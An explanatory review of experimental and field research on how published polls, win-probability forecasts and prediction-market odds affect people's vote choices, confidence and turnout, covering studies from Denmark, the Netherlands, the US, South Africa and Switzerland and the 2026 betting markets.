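A laboratory experiment that assigns people a side can't show whether polls change their political choices. In *The bandwagon effect in an online experiment with real political organisations*, Farjam (2021) instead had people vote on how to distribute $1,200 among groups that many of them already had opinions about.

In November 2018, Farjam recruited 1,113 Americans online and paid each of them $2. They voted for one of three organisations on each of four issues (abortion and families, the environment, firearms, and immigration). On the environment, for example, the options were Greenpeace, the National Wildlife Federation and the Heartland Institute, which denies climate change. About half of the participants saw poll results before they voted.

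The polls raised the vote for the most popular organisation by an average of 7%. This probably means percentage points, because Farjam also describes the gain as "an additional 7% of the votes". An organisation with 50% of the votes would then rise to 57%, whereas a 7% relative increase would take it only to 53.5%.

Strategic voting is an unlikely explanation for the leader's gain. Strategic voters would mainly abandon the organisation in third place, but the leader gained from both others. The effect was also about the same under majority rule as under proportional representation, where a vote for a small organisation is less likely to be wasted. Turnout can't explain the gain either, because people could abstain only by leaving and giving up their payment, and only two did. The remaining explanation is that people changed their choice because an option was popular.

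The stakes were real but low. The $1,200 came to about a dollar per participant, and none of it went to the voters. Someone with no strong view on immigration groups lost very little by voting with the majority, and might be more careful when choosing a government.

### Rising parties

Survey experiments ask about real parties, but they usually record only what people say they will do. Dahlgaard, Hansen and colleagues (2017), in *How Election Polls Shape Voting Behaviour*, surveyed 3,011 Danes in January 2014. Four-fifths first read an invented newspaper article about a new poll, with a graph and comments from a professor of political science. In two versions, the Social Democrats, who actually had about 21%, had gained or lost five points. In the other two, the Conservatives, who had about 4%, had gained or lost two points. The remaining fifth read no article.

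For both parties, people who read about a gain were more likely to say they would vote for the party than people who read about a loss. With about 600 people in each group, the difference for the Social Democrats must have been roughly four points to be statistically significant, which is a lot for a single article. When Dahlgaard and colleagues combined the results for the two parties, good news also raised support compared with no news. Bad news appeared to lower support, but the drop was too small to rule out chance.

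The professor's comments and the graph may have caused part of the effect. For the Social Democrats, the graph's vertical axis did not start at zero, which makes a change look bigger. Dahlgaard and colleagues kept these features because real newspapers present polls this way, so they can't tell how much of the effect came from the poll numbers.

A much larger Dutch survey experiment, with 23,421 people, helps to separate the two. It used parties' real poll results from the previous weeks. The results alone did not change how people said they would vote, but emphasising that a party had grown raised its support. Dahlgaard and colleagues count this as evidence for a bandwagon effect, which is fair if the effect means a response to growth.

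Barnfield found the same contrast between growth and size, as Labour's rise attracted voters while Biden's lead put them off. Barnfield also found that people think a growing party is more likely to win, even when it is behind. News of growth may therefore change what voters expect, whereas news of a lead often repeats what they already know. If so, a headline about a party's two-point rise could matter more than one about its ten-point lead.

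### Popular policies

Polls about policies give researchers a simpler test, because there is no candidate to feel sorry for and usually no reason to vote strategically. In late 2011, American researchers asked 234 people how likely they would be to vote for each of three proposals in a national referendum: more free trade agreements, fewer troops in Afghanistan and public money for election campaigns. After some unrelated questions, they told people that polls showed public support for the proposal at a randomly chosen figure between 20% and 80%, then asked again.

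People who saw 80% support were about 8 points more favourable than people who saw 20%. The effect was 13.5 points for free trade, but it was smaller and not statistically significant for the other two proposals. People who started with strong opinions moved least. Free trade was also the proposal on which party loyalty mattered least and people knew least about what others thought.

An effect of 8 points across a range of 60 is about 0.14 points for each point in the poll. If voters reacted to candidates the same way, b would be 0.14, and a candidate with 52% support would have a self-consistent forecast of about 52.3%, so the poll would hardly change the result.

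In *The problem of feedback loops*, Arnesen describes a Norwegian experiment in which this process could repeat. In autumn 2015, he and three colleagues asked a panel of citizens whether measles vaccination should be compulsory for children and whether Norway should take more Syrian refugees than planned. They divided the panel into successive groups. Each group saw how the previous group had answered, while a matching control group answered without this information. If polls created a feedback loop, the answers of the groups that saw them should have moved further from those of the controls with each successive group.

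About nine in ten people supported compulsory vaccination and six in ten wanted more refugees, whether or not they saw the polls. Compulsory vaccination had so few opponents that a bandwagon effect could have added little support, which makes the refugee question the better test. But refugees dominated the Norwegian news at the time, and many people probably had firm opinions on the subject.

Arnesen did find a hint of a bandwagon effect on vaccination, where people who changed their estimate of what others thought after seeing the polls also tended to move their own opinion towards the majority. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because the researchers chose at random who saw the polls but not who revised their estimates. Those who did may simply be more willing to change their answers in general.

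Farjam thinks that experiments like this one miss an effect because people have nothing at stake when they state an opinion and may give the answer that sounds best. This may partly explain why the two studies' results differ. But Farjam's participants also chose among organisations that some of them may hardly have known, so the opinions of others could have influenced them more.

### Mock campaigns in six countries

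Roy, Singh and Fournier (2021), in *The Power of Polls?*, tried to get closer to a real campaign. They ran ten experiments between 2014 and 2020 with about 22,000 participants in Argentina, Australia, Canada, England, New Zealand and the United States. Participants answered questions about their politics and then entered a simulated election, in which they could open links to information about the parties before voting. Some participants, chosen at random, saw a poll. In the earlier experiments, the researchers varied how far ahead the leading party was, and from 2017 they used the actual gap between the parties.

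Seeing a poll raised the leading party's vote share by an average of one percentage point, a difference that could be due to chance. Estimates from the ten experiments ranged from a loss of three points to a gain of three, and none was statistically significant. With so many participants, an average effect of much more than three points is unlikely. The third-placed party lost about one point, a statistically significant drop that could be due to strategic voting.

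Larger leads seemed to attract more votes. In the five experiments from 2014 to 2016, the leader gained three points when the poll showed a large lead and one point when it showed a small lead. Only the three-point gain was statistically significant, but the difference between the two gains could be due to chance. In one Canadian experiment, Roy and colleagues also tried hiding the parties' names in the poll, and in another they gave the numbers as text instead of a graph. Neither change made a clear difference to the leader's vote.

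The other main result is that people who saw a poll looked for less information. Across the ten experiments, they opened 0.30 fewer information links on average. Voters might feel that they have learned enough from the poll, or that a race with a clear leader is not worth studying. Either reaction would be worrying, because a poll could leave people less informed even if it barely affects the current vote.

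However, almost all of this drop comes from the five experiments held from 2014 to 2016, where people who saw a poll opened between 0.45 and 0.84 fewer links. In the five later experiments, the estimates range from 0.23 fewer links to 0.09 more, and none is statistically significant. The design seems to have changed at the same time, as the book's appendix lists graphs for the control groups only from 2017 onwards. In the earlier experiments, people who saw a poll may have opened fewer links just because they had something extra to look at. The later experiments are the better guide, and they give little reason to think that polls stop people from looking things up.

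### Who responds most

An average effect of one point could hide a larger effect on some voters. The clearest case in Roy and colleagues' data is people who do not identify with a party. Polls raised the leader's vote among them by about four points, but had no effect among people who do identify with one. Voters without a party have less reason to vote one way or the other, so they have more use for a hint from the polls. Similarly, in the American policy experiment, people with weak opinions shifted most.

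The evidence on political knowledge is less consistent. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues began with 1,131 Polish voters before the 2019 parliamentary election. They recorded who changed their voting intentions and in which direction, then compared these changes with many psychological traits. People who moved towards leading parties tended to know less about politics, while those who moved towards trailing parties tended to care more about fairness.

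A survey like this can't show that ignorance or a concern for fairness caused the changes. Lammers and colleagues therefore ran two further experiments, one in the United States and one in the European Union, in which they manipulated both factors in a simulated election. Low expertise increased the bandwagon effect, and concern about fairness increased the underdog effect. The two experiments had only about 290 participants in total, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

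Roy and colleagues, who studied far more people, found that polls had the same effect on the leader's vote among voters with more and less political knowledge. Dahlgaard and colleagues found no clear differences by age, sex, education or previous vote. The results may differ because general knowledge of politics matters less than knowledge of the particular choice. An expert on national politics may know nothing about the candidates in a simulated election, and would then have as much reason as anyone to look at the polls.

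Being undecided alone doesn't seem to make people more responsive to polls, since the bandwagon effect in the Dutch experiment was no stronger among undecided people. In Roy and colleagues' data, people with little confidence in polls reacted to them about as much as people with a lot. That is surprising if polls work by informing voters, but less so if they work as anchors.

### When intentions replace votes

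Many of these studies depend on people doing what they say they will do. Agranov and colleagues could check this because they recorded what people said and what they did. In their polls, 82% of people said they would vote, but only 42% of that group did. Of those who said they would abstain, 50% voted, so the answers were useless for predicting turnout. Answers about which side to support were much more reliable. Only 6% of those who said they would vote chose the other colour, although the prize gave them little reason to switch.

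This gap can also make a poll look influential when it is not. Agranov and colleagues report that sides with a small lead in the poll usually won by more than the poll had shown, while sides with a lead of more than three people won by less. They call the first pattern a bandwagon effect and the second an underdog effect. But if only about half of the people who promise to vote actually vote, a lead of four people in the poll shrinks to about two votes even if nobody reacts to the poll. They also note that some members of the smaller side had named the other colour in the poll, which made the lead look bigger than it was.

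A related problem is that survey experiments can miss changes in turnout. The Danish survey asked which party people would vote for if there were an election tomorrow. A Social Democrat who reads that the party is far ahead, and decides not to bother voting, would still answer "the Social Democrats". The survey can detect people who switch parties, but it misses people who stay home because they think their party is sure to win or lose. In Agranov's laboratory, a poll could help the leader only through turnout. To measure turnout, researchers have to follow people through real elections and check who voted.

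People may also guess what a study is about and give the answer they think the researchers want. Dahlgaard and colleagues tried to make this less likely by asking how people felt about every party on the ballot, not just the two in the articles. When money depends on a vote, people have some reason to answer carefully, but the sums are too small to make it like a real election.

### One poll, and controls who already know the polls

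Most of the survey experiments show people one poll and measure the effect minutes later. Participants in the Danish experiment had to keep the article on their screens for at least 30 seconds, and 89% could later identify what it was about. A voter in a real campaign may not notice a poll at all, or may see three that disagree, so the experiments are likely to overestimate the effect of one published poll. But a campaign produces dozens of polls, and if each one moves people slightly in the same direction, the total effect could be larger than any measured in a short experiment. None of these surveys shows whether the effect lasts a week.

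Experiments with real polls have the opposite problem, because the control group may already have seen the polls. Suppose that knowing a party is ahead raises its support by five points, and that 60% of voters know it before the experiment begins. Telling everyone in the treatment group then affects only the other 40%, and the measured effect is two points. The Dutch experiment and the later simulated campaigns could both underestimate the influence of polls for this reason. They measure the effect of one more reminder, which can help an editor decide whether to print another poll but cannot be used to predict what would happen in a country without polls.

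Invented polls avoid this problem because nobody can have seen them before. They also let researchers test larger changes in support than real parties usually experience in a short time. The American policy experiment compared 20% support with 80%. A shift of 20 points would already be unusual and, based on the experiment's figures, would change people's own support by less than three points.

Voters give biased answers when asked whether a poll has influenced them. *Why Do People Underestimate Polling Effects?* (2025) compared people's own estimates with measured changes in their attitudes, using two surveys that questioned a total of 1,001 participants twice each. People underestimated a poll's effect on them when it had weakened an attitude they already held, but not when it had strengthened one. This was true whether they had moved towards the majority or away from it.

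The bias matters because voters whose support for a candidate has weakened are the most likely to change an election, and they also tend to overlook the poll's part in weakening that support. In the 1940 study of Erie County, only a few of those who changed their minds said that polls had influenced them, but the true number may have been higher.

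## Experiments on win probabilities and the case of betting odds

Most of the experiments so far showed people vote shares. Many voters now also see win probabilities, which can be high even when the lead in votes is small.

If a candidate leads by two points, and the standard error of that lead (roughly, the typical size of the error) is three points, the chance of winning is about 75%. A newspaper might call the same race a statistical tie, because the lead is smaller than the margin of error, which is about two standard errors, or six points. If either the lead doubles or the standard error halves, the chance of winning rises to about 91%.

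### What people take from a probability

In a survey of 4,151 Americans, Westwood and colleagues tested how people interpret expected vote shares and chances of winning. Everyone read about an imaginary Senate race between candidate A, who shared most of their views, and candidate B, who did not. Some people saw A's expected vote share, some saw A's chance of winning, and others saw both. The vote shares ranged from 45% to 55%, and the researchers calculated the matching chances of winning, which ranged from 13% to 87%.

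People who saw only the win probability were more certain who would win, by an average of seven points on a 100-point scale. The difference was larger when A was ahead. At the top of the range, their answers looked like this:

| Forecast shown | Vote share people expected for A | Chance of winning people gave A |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

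People who saw the probability expected a landslide, while people who saw the vote share thought A was only slightly more likely to win than to lose. Each group was better at judging the number it had seen.

Some people confused the win probability with the vote share. Of those who saw only the win probability, 8.6% gave almost exactly that number as A's vote share. Coincidence explains little of this, because only 0.6% of those who saw just the vote share gave an answer that close to the matching win probability. Among people who saw both numbers, the figure was 2.1%, so showing them together seems to prevent most of the confusion.

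Half of the people in the survey who saw a vote share also saw a margin of error of two points either way. The margin made no difference to their estimates or their certainty.

About 93% of people said they would vote in this imaginary election, whichever forecast they saw. Westwood and colleagues found some signs that extreme probabilities lowered this figure slightly, but they call the result exploratory. Saying yes in a survey also takes much less effort than voting.

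### A game with a price for voting

In a second experiment, Westwood and colleagues gave 1,171 people $15 each and put them on one of two teams for each of five rounds. A player gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Voting cost $1, and the researchers told players it made a win more likely. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw their team's expected vote share and its chance of winning. The researchers chose both numbers at random but presented them as based on a poll of the players.

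Players voted less often as the win probability moved away from 50%. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points at 70% and by 6.9 points at 90% (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 10.2).

A player who cared only about money should have voted only if the chance of deciding the result was above one in four, since winning instead of losing was worth $4. Players do not seem to have calculated this. In follow-up experiments, the researchers told players that their group had anywhere from four to about 500 members, and the size made no difference, although one vote is far more likely to decide the result in a group of four. Players seem to have considered only whether the race was still open. This makes the game somewhat more relevant to large elections, though 500 players are still far fewer than a national electorate.

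The vote share had no detectable effect on voting. Westwood and colleagues conclude that probabilities discourage voters in a way that vote shares do not, but the game is weaker evidence for this difference than for the drop in voting. Players always saw both numbers, and someone who knows a team's chance of winning has little use for its vote share, so the game doesn't show how people would react to a vote share alone. The estimate of the vote share's effect is also imprecise. For a vote share ten points from a tie, the furthest anyone saw, the published figures are compatible with anything from a five-point drop in voting to a two-point rise.

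### The 2016 election

To find out how many voters might have seen such forecasts, Westwood and colleagues studied media coverage from August 2016 to the day before the election. Cable news mentioned win probabilities about 16 times a day, more often on channels with liberal audiences. Twitter users posted about 282,000 links to the main probability forecasts and about 28,000 to the main collections of polls. The sites that published win probabilities, including FiveThirtyEight and *The New York Times*, all had audiences that leaned left. RealClearPolitics, whose audience leaned right, published polling averages without probabilities.

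Democrats were also unusually confident that year. In a long-running national survey, more than 30% of them expected the leading candidate to "win by quite a bit", a larger share than in other recent elections. Between 1952 and 2016, people who expected a clear win were about 2.5% less likely to vote than people who expected a close race, even after accounting for past voting and how close the race actually was.

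Hillary Clinton lost Michigan by 0.2 points, Pennsylvania by 0.7 and Wisconsin by 0.8. Westwood and colleagues argue that win probabilities may have reduced turnout enough to be an important factor in the result, if Democrats were more affected than Republicans.

The condition about Democrats is the weakest part of the argument. If a forecast keeps equal numbers of both candidates' supporters at home, the margin hardly changes. In the survey experiment, probabilities raised people's certainty more when their own candidate was ahead. But in the game, where people decided whether to vote, the researchers found no evidence that the leading team's members reacted differently from the trailing team's. The argument that forecasts hurt Clinton therefore depends mostly on who read them.

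As an invented example, suppose that 100,000 of a state's million likely voters follow the forecasts, and that 65,000 of them support Clinton and 35,000 support Trump. If the forecasts lead 5% of each group to stay home, Clinton loses 3,250 votes and Trump loses 1,750. The margin shifts toward Trump by 1,500 votes, or about 0.15 points. That is close to the gap in Michigan, but Clinton would have needed more than Michigan to win, and the gap in Pennsylvania was much larger.

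Nobody knows the true values of these numbers. The game did not involve a real election, and the national survey shows only that confidence and abstention are correlated. People who already cared less about the election might have been more willing to assume that it was decided.

### The argument with FiveThirtyEight

The hosts of FiveThirtyEight's politics podcast criticised an early version of the research, which appeared in 2018. They pointed out that people judged a candidate's chances more accurately after seeing a probability than after seeing a vote share, which seemed to contradict the claim that probabilities confuse the public.

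In *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper*, Messing accepted the point about accuracy but replied that the paper's claim was about confusion. People given a win probability greatly overestimated the leader's vote share, and some confused the probability with the vote share. He also agreed that the research could not show whether forecasts had decided the 2016 election or how people react to a forecast presented within a news story.

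Both sides are partly right, because the two formats cause opposite mistakes. Editors should print the win probability if they want readers to know who will probably win, and the vote share if they want readers to know how many people support each side.

The hosts also asked how 55% of the vote, with a margin of error of two points, could be equivalent to an 87% chance of winning. Messing published the calculation in reply, and it shows that they are not equivalent. It bases the margin of error on the average of 20 simulated surveys, which has a standard error of about one point, but bases the win probability on the spread of the individual surveys, which is about 4.5 points. With a standard error of one point, a candidate on 55% would be practically certain to win. An 87% chance would require a margin of error of about nine points.

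So the survey did not give people the same information in two forms, although the researchers meant it to. The mistake probably had little effect on the main comparison, since people ignored the margin of error. But it means people who saw the two-point margin underestimated the candidate's chances by even more than the researchers thought. The mistake does not affect the game, because the researchers chose its numbers at random.

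The statistician Andrew Gelman and the political scientist Julia Azari, whom Messing quotes, also prefer to avoid win probabilities and recommend reporting the estimated vote share with a margin of error. This would probably stop readers from expecting landslides. But if most readers ignore the margin, as they did in the survey, they will be less certain of the result without understanding the uncertainty any better.

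### Four ways to draw a forecast

A forecaster can also show uncertainty in a picture. For *Swaying the Public?*, Yang, Cai and colleagues built a website that forecast the 2022 US elections for governor and randomly gave each visitor one of four displays. The first was a single chart of 100 dots, each standing for one possible result. The second had a separate dot chart for each candidate, and the third had shaded bars covering each candidate's likely range. The fourth was an animation of balls bouncing down through rows of pegs.

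The study began with 1,327 people in 15 states. Of these, 1,020 came back before the polls closed to look at the forecast for their own state, and 884 returned after the election, when the website also showed the result.

Emotions and trust changed more than intentions did. Before the election, when the website favoured a Democrat, people's positive emotions were 0.35 points higher on a seven-point scale than in the first survey, and their negative emotions were 0.30 points lower. Their trust in forecasts rose by 0.50 points when the website favoured a Democrat and by 0.82 points when it favoured a Republican. Every group saw a forecast, so other events could have caused part of these changes, although Yang and colleagues estimate that the passage of time had much smaller effects.

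People first reported their intentions to vote or give money after they had seen a forecast, so the study can't show whether a forecast makes people more or less willing to vote than no forecast. It can only compare the displays and track people's intentions after the result. When a Republican was the favourite, people who saw the bars rated their intention to vote 0.78 points higher than people who saw the single dot chart, with a 95% interval from 0.31 to 1.30. That is a large difference for a change of graphics, but it is one of many comparisons and may not appear in another election. After the election, people were slightly more willing to contribute to future campaigns, by about 0.18 points.

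Participants' own explanations suggest that average effects on turnout may be small because forecasts encourage some people to vote and discourage others, while many said they would vote regardless. When their candidate was ahead, 100 responses said the forecast might discourage voting and 74 said it might encourage it. When their candidate was behind, 61 mentioned discouragement and 92 mentioned encouragement. The participants were also unusually active in politics, as 77% of those who finished the study said they had voted, compared with a national turnout of 46%.

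The website's forecast was wrong about the winner in only one of the 15 states, Nevada. Yang and colleagues estimate that this lowered trust there by 0.28 points compared with a correct forecast. *In Dice We Trust* (2024), by Yang, Mortenson and colleagues, studied repeated errors by taking 498 people through ten simulated presidential elections, some of which the favourite lost. Participants kept more trust over time when they saw written summaries or dot charts than when they saw bars or the animation.

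They also tried adjusting the displayed forecasts to offset people's tendency to treat a likely winner as certain to win, but this had little effect on trust. People in Westwood's survey made the opposite mistake and gave chances too close to 50%. A forecaster who wants to correct for readers' errors first has to know which way they will err, and that may depend on how they are asked.

### Betting on the 2026 midterms

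Prediction markets also produce win probabilities. On the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket, a price of 75 cents suggests a 75% chance of winning. These odds change all day. Anyone with enough money can try to move them, which is not true of a poll. The exchanges can also stay open during a poll blackout.

Traders had bet more than $220 million on the 2026 congressional races by 30 September that year, compared with $92 million in the whole 2024 campaign, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a research group (Lang and Price, *Inside the booming market for US midterm election bets*, 2026). Kalshi's total for all election markets in the 2026 campaign was more than $2.5 billion (Reuters, *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises*, 2026), up from $1.3 billion in 2024, a presidential year.

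Lang and Price report that the top 1% of accounts on Polymarket's international site placed 70% of the money bet on congressional races. The odds there may therefore reflect the opinions of far fewer people than the total amount bet suggests. Many of the more obscure markets had hardly any trading.

Candidates and their staff have also placed bets. Kalshi suspended Laurie Buckhout, a Republican candidate for Congress in North Carolina, for three years and fined her for trading on her own race, according to ABC News' *2026's elections could test how heavy trading on prediction markets affects races* (2026). She was one of a handful of candidates the company suspended. Kalshi also said it had blocked "dozens" of trades by campaign insiders, but Garrett (2026) reported in *Campaign staffers keep trying to bet on races* that at least one got through.

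Insiders may know about private polls or coming announcements, and a candidate can decide some outcomes alone. For example, the exchanges offer contracts on when candidates will drop out, so a candidate could bet on withdrawing and then withdraw.

ABC News found that election officials were mainly worried about public confidence. Some feared that people would trust elections less if they thought gamblers were influencing the results. Others planned to explain to voters that betting odds differ from polls and vote counts.

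### Odds and the Los Angeles count

The Los Angeles mayoral primary on 2 June showed why. The top two candidates would go on to a second round in November. On election night, Spencer Pratt, a Republican, was in second place, ahead of Nithya Raman, a city council member. But the first votes counted in California tend to favour Republicans, as *Kalshi Asks Influencers to Take Down Sponsored Conspiracy Posts* (Pearl, 2026) explains. Pratt's lead over Raman shrank with each new batch of votes, and he finished behind two Democrats.

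The odds had given Pratt more than a 75% chance of reaching the second round. By 5 June they gave Raman 95%, although Pratt was still ahead in the count. *Jamie Kennedy Blasts LA Mayoral Election Swing* (Wu, 2026) quotes a pro-Pratt actor who called this change "a literal crime scene". Others online cited the earlier odds as evidence that officials had cheated Pratt out of his place.

Neither number was evidence of fraud. Even if 75% was the right estimate, a candidate with that chance would still fail one time in four. The later 95% was a forecast of the final count, and it could favour Raman while she was still behind because traders expected the remaining votes to help her. The people who accused officials seem to have treated the odds as if they were early results.

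The exchanges had helped to spread the accusations. Allyn and Joffe-Block (2026) reported in *Kalshi and Polymarket crack down on paid influencers claiming election fraud* that some of the posts came from influencers the exchanges had paid. On 5 June, Kalshi asked for its sponsored posts to be taken down. According to Pearl, similar posts linked to Polymarket were still up the next day, before that company acted too. By then Pratt had also begun to question how California counts votes.

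### What the companies say, and how the markets did

Kalshi and Polymarket deny that their business is gambling or a danger to democracy. They told ABC News that trading on their sites is much like trading stocks or bonds before an election to protect against a new government's policies. Both say they have rules against insider trading. Kalshi also argues that manipulation corrects itself, because if someone pushes a price too high, other traders can profit by betting against it.

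This defence is more convincing for a market on a Senate race with millions of dollars at stake than for one with hardly any trading. Even when other traders correct false odds, donors and reporters could see them first if the correction takes a few hours.

Both companies also point to their accuracy. Polymarket says its election markets are right 98% of the time one day before a vote. But most races have an obvious favourite by then. If 95 of 100 races are safe, a forecaster who names those favourites and gets three of the other five right also scores 98%. Kalshi offers a better measure. It says events with a 60% chance on its exchange happen nearly 60% of the time.

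In November 2026, prediction markets correctly favoured the Democrats to win both the House and the Senate. Their most notable miss was in South Carolina, where the Democrat Annie Andrews won a Senate seat, Reuters reported. They had also strongly favoured a losing candidate in Wisconsin's primary for governor, though the polls were far off in that race too. An analysis by *The New York Times*, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that the markets were no better than election forecasts for most of the campaign, but did better near election day, when polls and forecasts were out of date.

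### Whether odds change votes

None of these episodes shows that odds changed anyone's vote. In Los Angeles, people had already voted when the argument began, so the odds could affect only their trust in the count. Comparing turnout between races with close and lopsided odds would not show whether odds affect voting, because lopsided races also differ in other ways, such as how hard the candidates campaign.

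Westwood's game gives an indirect reason to expect betting odds to have some effect on turnout, since a price of 90 cents gives voters much the same number as a 90% forecast or an AI system's estimate of 90%. But voters might trust a price more than a forecast because people have put money on it, or less because they see it as gambling. To measure the effect, researchers could show real odds to randomly chosen voters during a campaign and check official records of who voted.

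## What published polls did in real campaigns

Researchers have run this kind of experiment with polls and other news about how close a race is, mostly to test whether people are more likely to vote when they think their vote might decide the result.

In surveys, people who expect a close race are more likely to report voting, but the expectation may not be the reason. *Pivotality and Turnout* (Enos and Fowler, 2014) reports a gap of seven percentage points in US presidential elections from 1952 to 2008. The people who expected a close race were also seven points more likely to have voted in the previous election, which the current race can't have influenced.

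### Telling voters that a race is close

In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) showed some voters a poll with a close race and others a poll with a clear leader. People changed their expectations after seeing the polls, though they overestimated the chance of a very close result. Their beliefs about closeness made no difference to whether they voted. A second, much larger experiment during the 2014 elections for governor also found little relationship between polls and turnout. Gerber and colleagues caution that the strength of this evidence depends on assumptions about how much the polls changed people's beliefs.

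Enos and Fowler found an election in which people could easily believe that their vote might matter. In November 2010, Geraldo Alicea and Peter Durant each won exactly 6,587 votes for a seat in the Massachusetts House of Representatives. They faced each other again in a special election the following May. In the three days before it, student volunteers phoned registered voters to remind them about the election. They also told a randomly chosen group that the last election had ended in an exact tie and that there was a high chance their vote could make a difference. Enos and Fowler then checked town records to see who had voted.

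The evidence that these calls changed beliefs is indirect. In a separate survey just before the election, only 41% of people knew about the tie, so most people who heard about it from a caller probably hadn't known. Callers also noted reactions such as stories about a friend whose failure to vote had supposedly decided the result.

People assigned to hear about the tie were 0.6 percentage points more likely to vote than those assigned to the plain reminder. This comparison is weak evidence of the news's effect, because the callers spoke to only about 8% of the people in the two groups. If the news had raised turnout by five points among those who heard it, the difference between the full groups would have been only about 0.4 points. Among people who took the call, the difference was 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from about −4.5 to 6.9, so the experiment rules out a very large effect but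 not a modest one.

Hearing about the tie raised turnout most, by 18.5 points, among people who had not known about the special election but had voted in at least three of the previous nine elections. The increase was 1.8 points among less frequent voters. The first group had only 139 people, so the 18.5-point estimate is unreliable. But it makes sense that news of a close race would mainly affect people who vote often and need only a small push.

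Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024), in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, reached the opposite conclusion from the earlier experiments. They object that some of those experiments compared a message about closeness with a message about something else, so other differences in wording could also have affected the results.

### Just ahead and just behind

A field experiment in South Africa found that the effect of a poll depended on which party was ahead. Before the 2016 municipal elections, Orkin (2016), in *Information on polls, turnout and partisanship in South Africa's first competitive election*, randomly divided 2,023 people around Soweto into four groups. One was a control group, and another received only basic information, such as the date and how to vote. The other two received the same information and were also told in person about a real poll.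 One of these groups heard about a poll that had the governing African National Congress (ANC) two points ahead, and the other heard about a poll from two weeks later that had the opposition Democratic Alliance three points ahead.

Brookings' *Figures of the week* reports that the polls had a large effect on voting, but only among people who heard that the party they felt closest to was slightly ahead. The experiment used verified turnout as well as people's own reports. The Mind and Behaviour Research Group's *How does providing polling information about electoral competition* concludes that voters rely on crude rules of thumb and give too much weight to whether a party is just winning or just losing.

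This is hard to explain by the pivotal probability. Both polls showed a close race, so supporters of either party had about the same reason to vote whichever poll they saw. Sampling error could also explain much of the difference between a two-point lead and a three-point deficit. If many voters react this way, the response function has an upward jump where the parties are level, and a forecast of a narrow win for either party could come true.

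Kreft and Orkin (2026) registered a *Pre-Analysis Plan* for a similar experiment from 2019, in which people heard about hypothetical polls with ANC leads of different sizes. Varying the lead could help separate the effect of being ahead from the effect of the size of the lead.

### Daily ballots in Geneva

Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout*, studied polls published nationwide in Switzerland. Swiss citizens vote on national questions two to four times a year and receive their ballot papers at home. In the canton of Geneva, about 90% of voters return them by post, and officials record how many arrive each day. The public broadcaster usually releases its final poll 11 days before the vote, because Switzerland allows no new polls in the last ten days. The researchers could therefore compare turnout just before and just after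 each poll.

The study covered 52 voting days between 2001 and 2019. When a ballot had several questions, it used the poll on the one voters rated most important. Its measure of closeness was the trailing side's share in the poll, which averaged about 38%, with a standard deviation of 7.65 points. A poll one standard deviation closer than average would show a split of about 54% to 46% instead of 62% to 38%.

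Close votes in Switzerland also tend to concern more important questions and attract more advertising, but those differences should affect turnout before the poll too. Before the poll, ballots arrived at about the same rate whether or not the poll later showed a close vote. On each of the three days after the poll, a poll one standard deviation closer raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points among people who had not yet voted. About 4.6% of these people vote on an average day, so the number of daily ballots rose by nearly a tenth.

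Over three days this adds up to about 1.2 points. Some of these people might have voted anyway and posted their ballots sooner. In that case turnout should have been lower on later days, but the estimates for those days are all above zero. Those estimates are imprecise, though, and if close polls did not raise total turnout, chance would produce a combined effect this large about one time in eleven. So the evidence for a jump right after the poll is stronger than the evidence for higher turnout overall.

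People may also wait for a poll before they vote, as they might for an exit poll. This is less of a problem in Switzerland, because voters there expect a poll before every vote and don't know in advance whether it will be close.

### Advertising, newspapers and the first polls

Campaigns might have caused the jump by reacting to the poll. Swiss law bans political advertising on television and radio, so Bursztyn and colleagues counted advertisements in Geneva's two main newspapers. Advertisements increased after close polls, but only on the third day, generally too late to affect the ballots counted by then. Voters could react faster, since a ballot posted on the day of the poll could arrive the next day. Campaigners can also react quickly by email and phone, which the count would miss.

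If people were responding to the polls, turnout should have risen most where newspapers covered the polls most. The researchers tested this in all 26 cantons, using 37 votes and 50 newspapers. When a poll was one standard deviation closer than average, three or four more articles about polls in a canton's newspapers were associated with turnout about half a percentage point higher. Neither advertising nor the importance voters attached to the question explained this.

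Editors might write more about polls when they know local readers are interested. The researchers therefore repeated the test using only newspapers read mainly in another canton, and found a slightly smaller effect. They call this evidence suggestive, because a newspaper's readers in different cantons may have similar politics.

Another test used the introduction of national polls in 1998. Before then, people could still guess how close a vote would be by talking to their neighbours, but this worked only if the neighbours were politically similar to the rest of the country. The researchers divided 2,176 municipalities into two groups by how well their own results had matched the closeness of national votes. They then compared how much turnout rose when the national result was one standard deviation closer:

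| Type of municipality | Before national polls | After national polls began |
|---|---|---|
| Typical of the country | 1.7 points | 2.5 points |
| Not typical of the country | 0.7 points | 2.7 points |

The gap between the two groups disappeared once everyone could see the same polls. This suggests that polls raised turnout by changing what people expected. But other sources of national information, such as news websites, also spread after 1998 and could have had a similar effect. The researchers did check that the less typical places had not simply become more responsive to votes that drew high turnout nationally.

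### Why the experiments found less

The Geneva result of 1.2 points is compatible with the Massachusetts result, because it falls well within the range of −4.5 to 6.9 among people who took the call. Gerber and colleagues' findings are harder to reconcile with the Swiss study because their second experiment was much larger.

One possible explanation is that the control group already knew the polls, as in some of the survey experiments, or saw them before voting. Gerber and colleagues measured beliefs two weeks before the election, as Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2017) point out in *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout*, an earlier version of the Swiss study. By the time people voted, both groups might have seen the same news and had the same expectations again. This is plausible for governor's races, which usually get a lot of coverage. It explains less in Massachusetts,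 where the calls came in the last three days and most people did not know about the tie.

Even if such changes in belief only partly fade, their effect on turnout can become very hard to detect. The Geneva results imply that turnout rises by about 0.16 points for each point of closeness. If a poll has raised the trailing side's expected share by two points more in the treatment group than in the control group by election day, turnout should be about 0.3 points higher in the treatment group. An experiment would need roughly 400,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, or somewhat fewer if the researchers also used records of past turnout.

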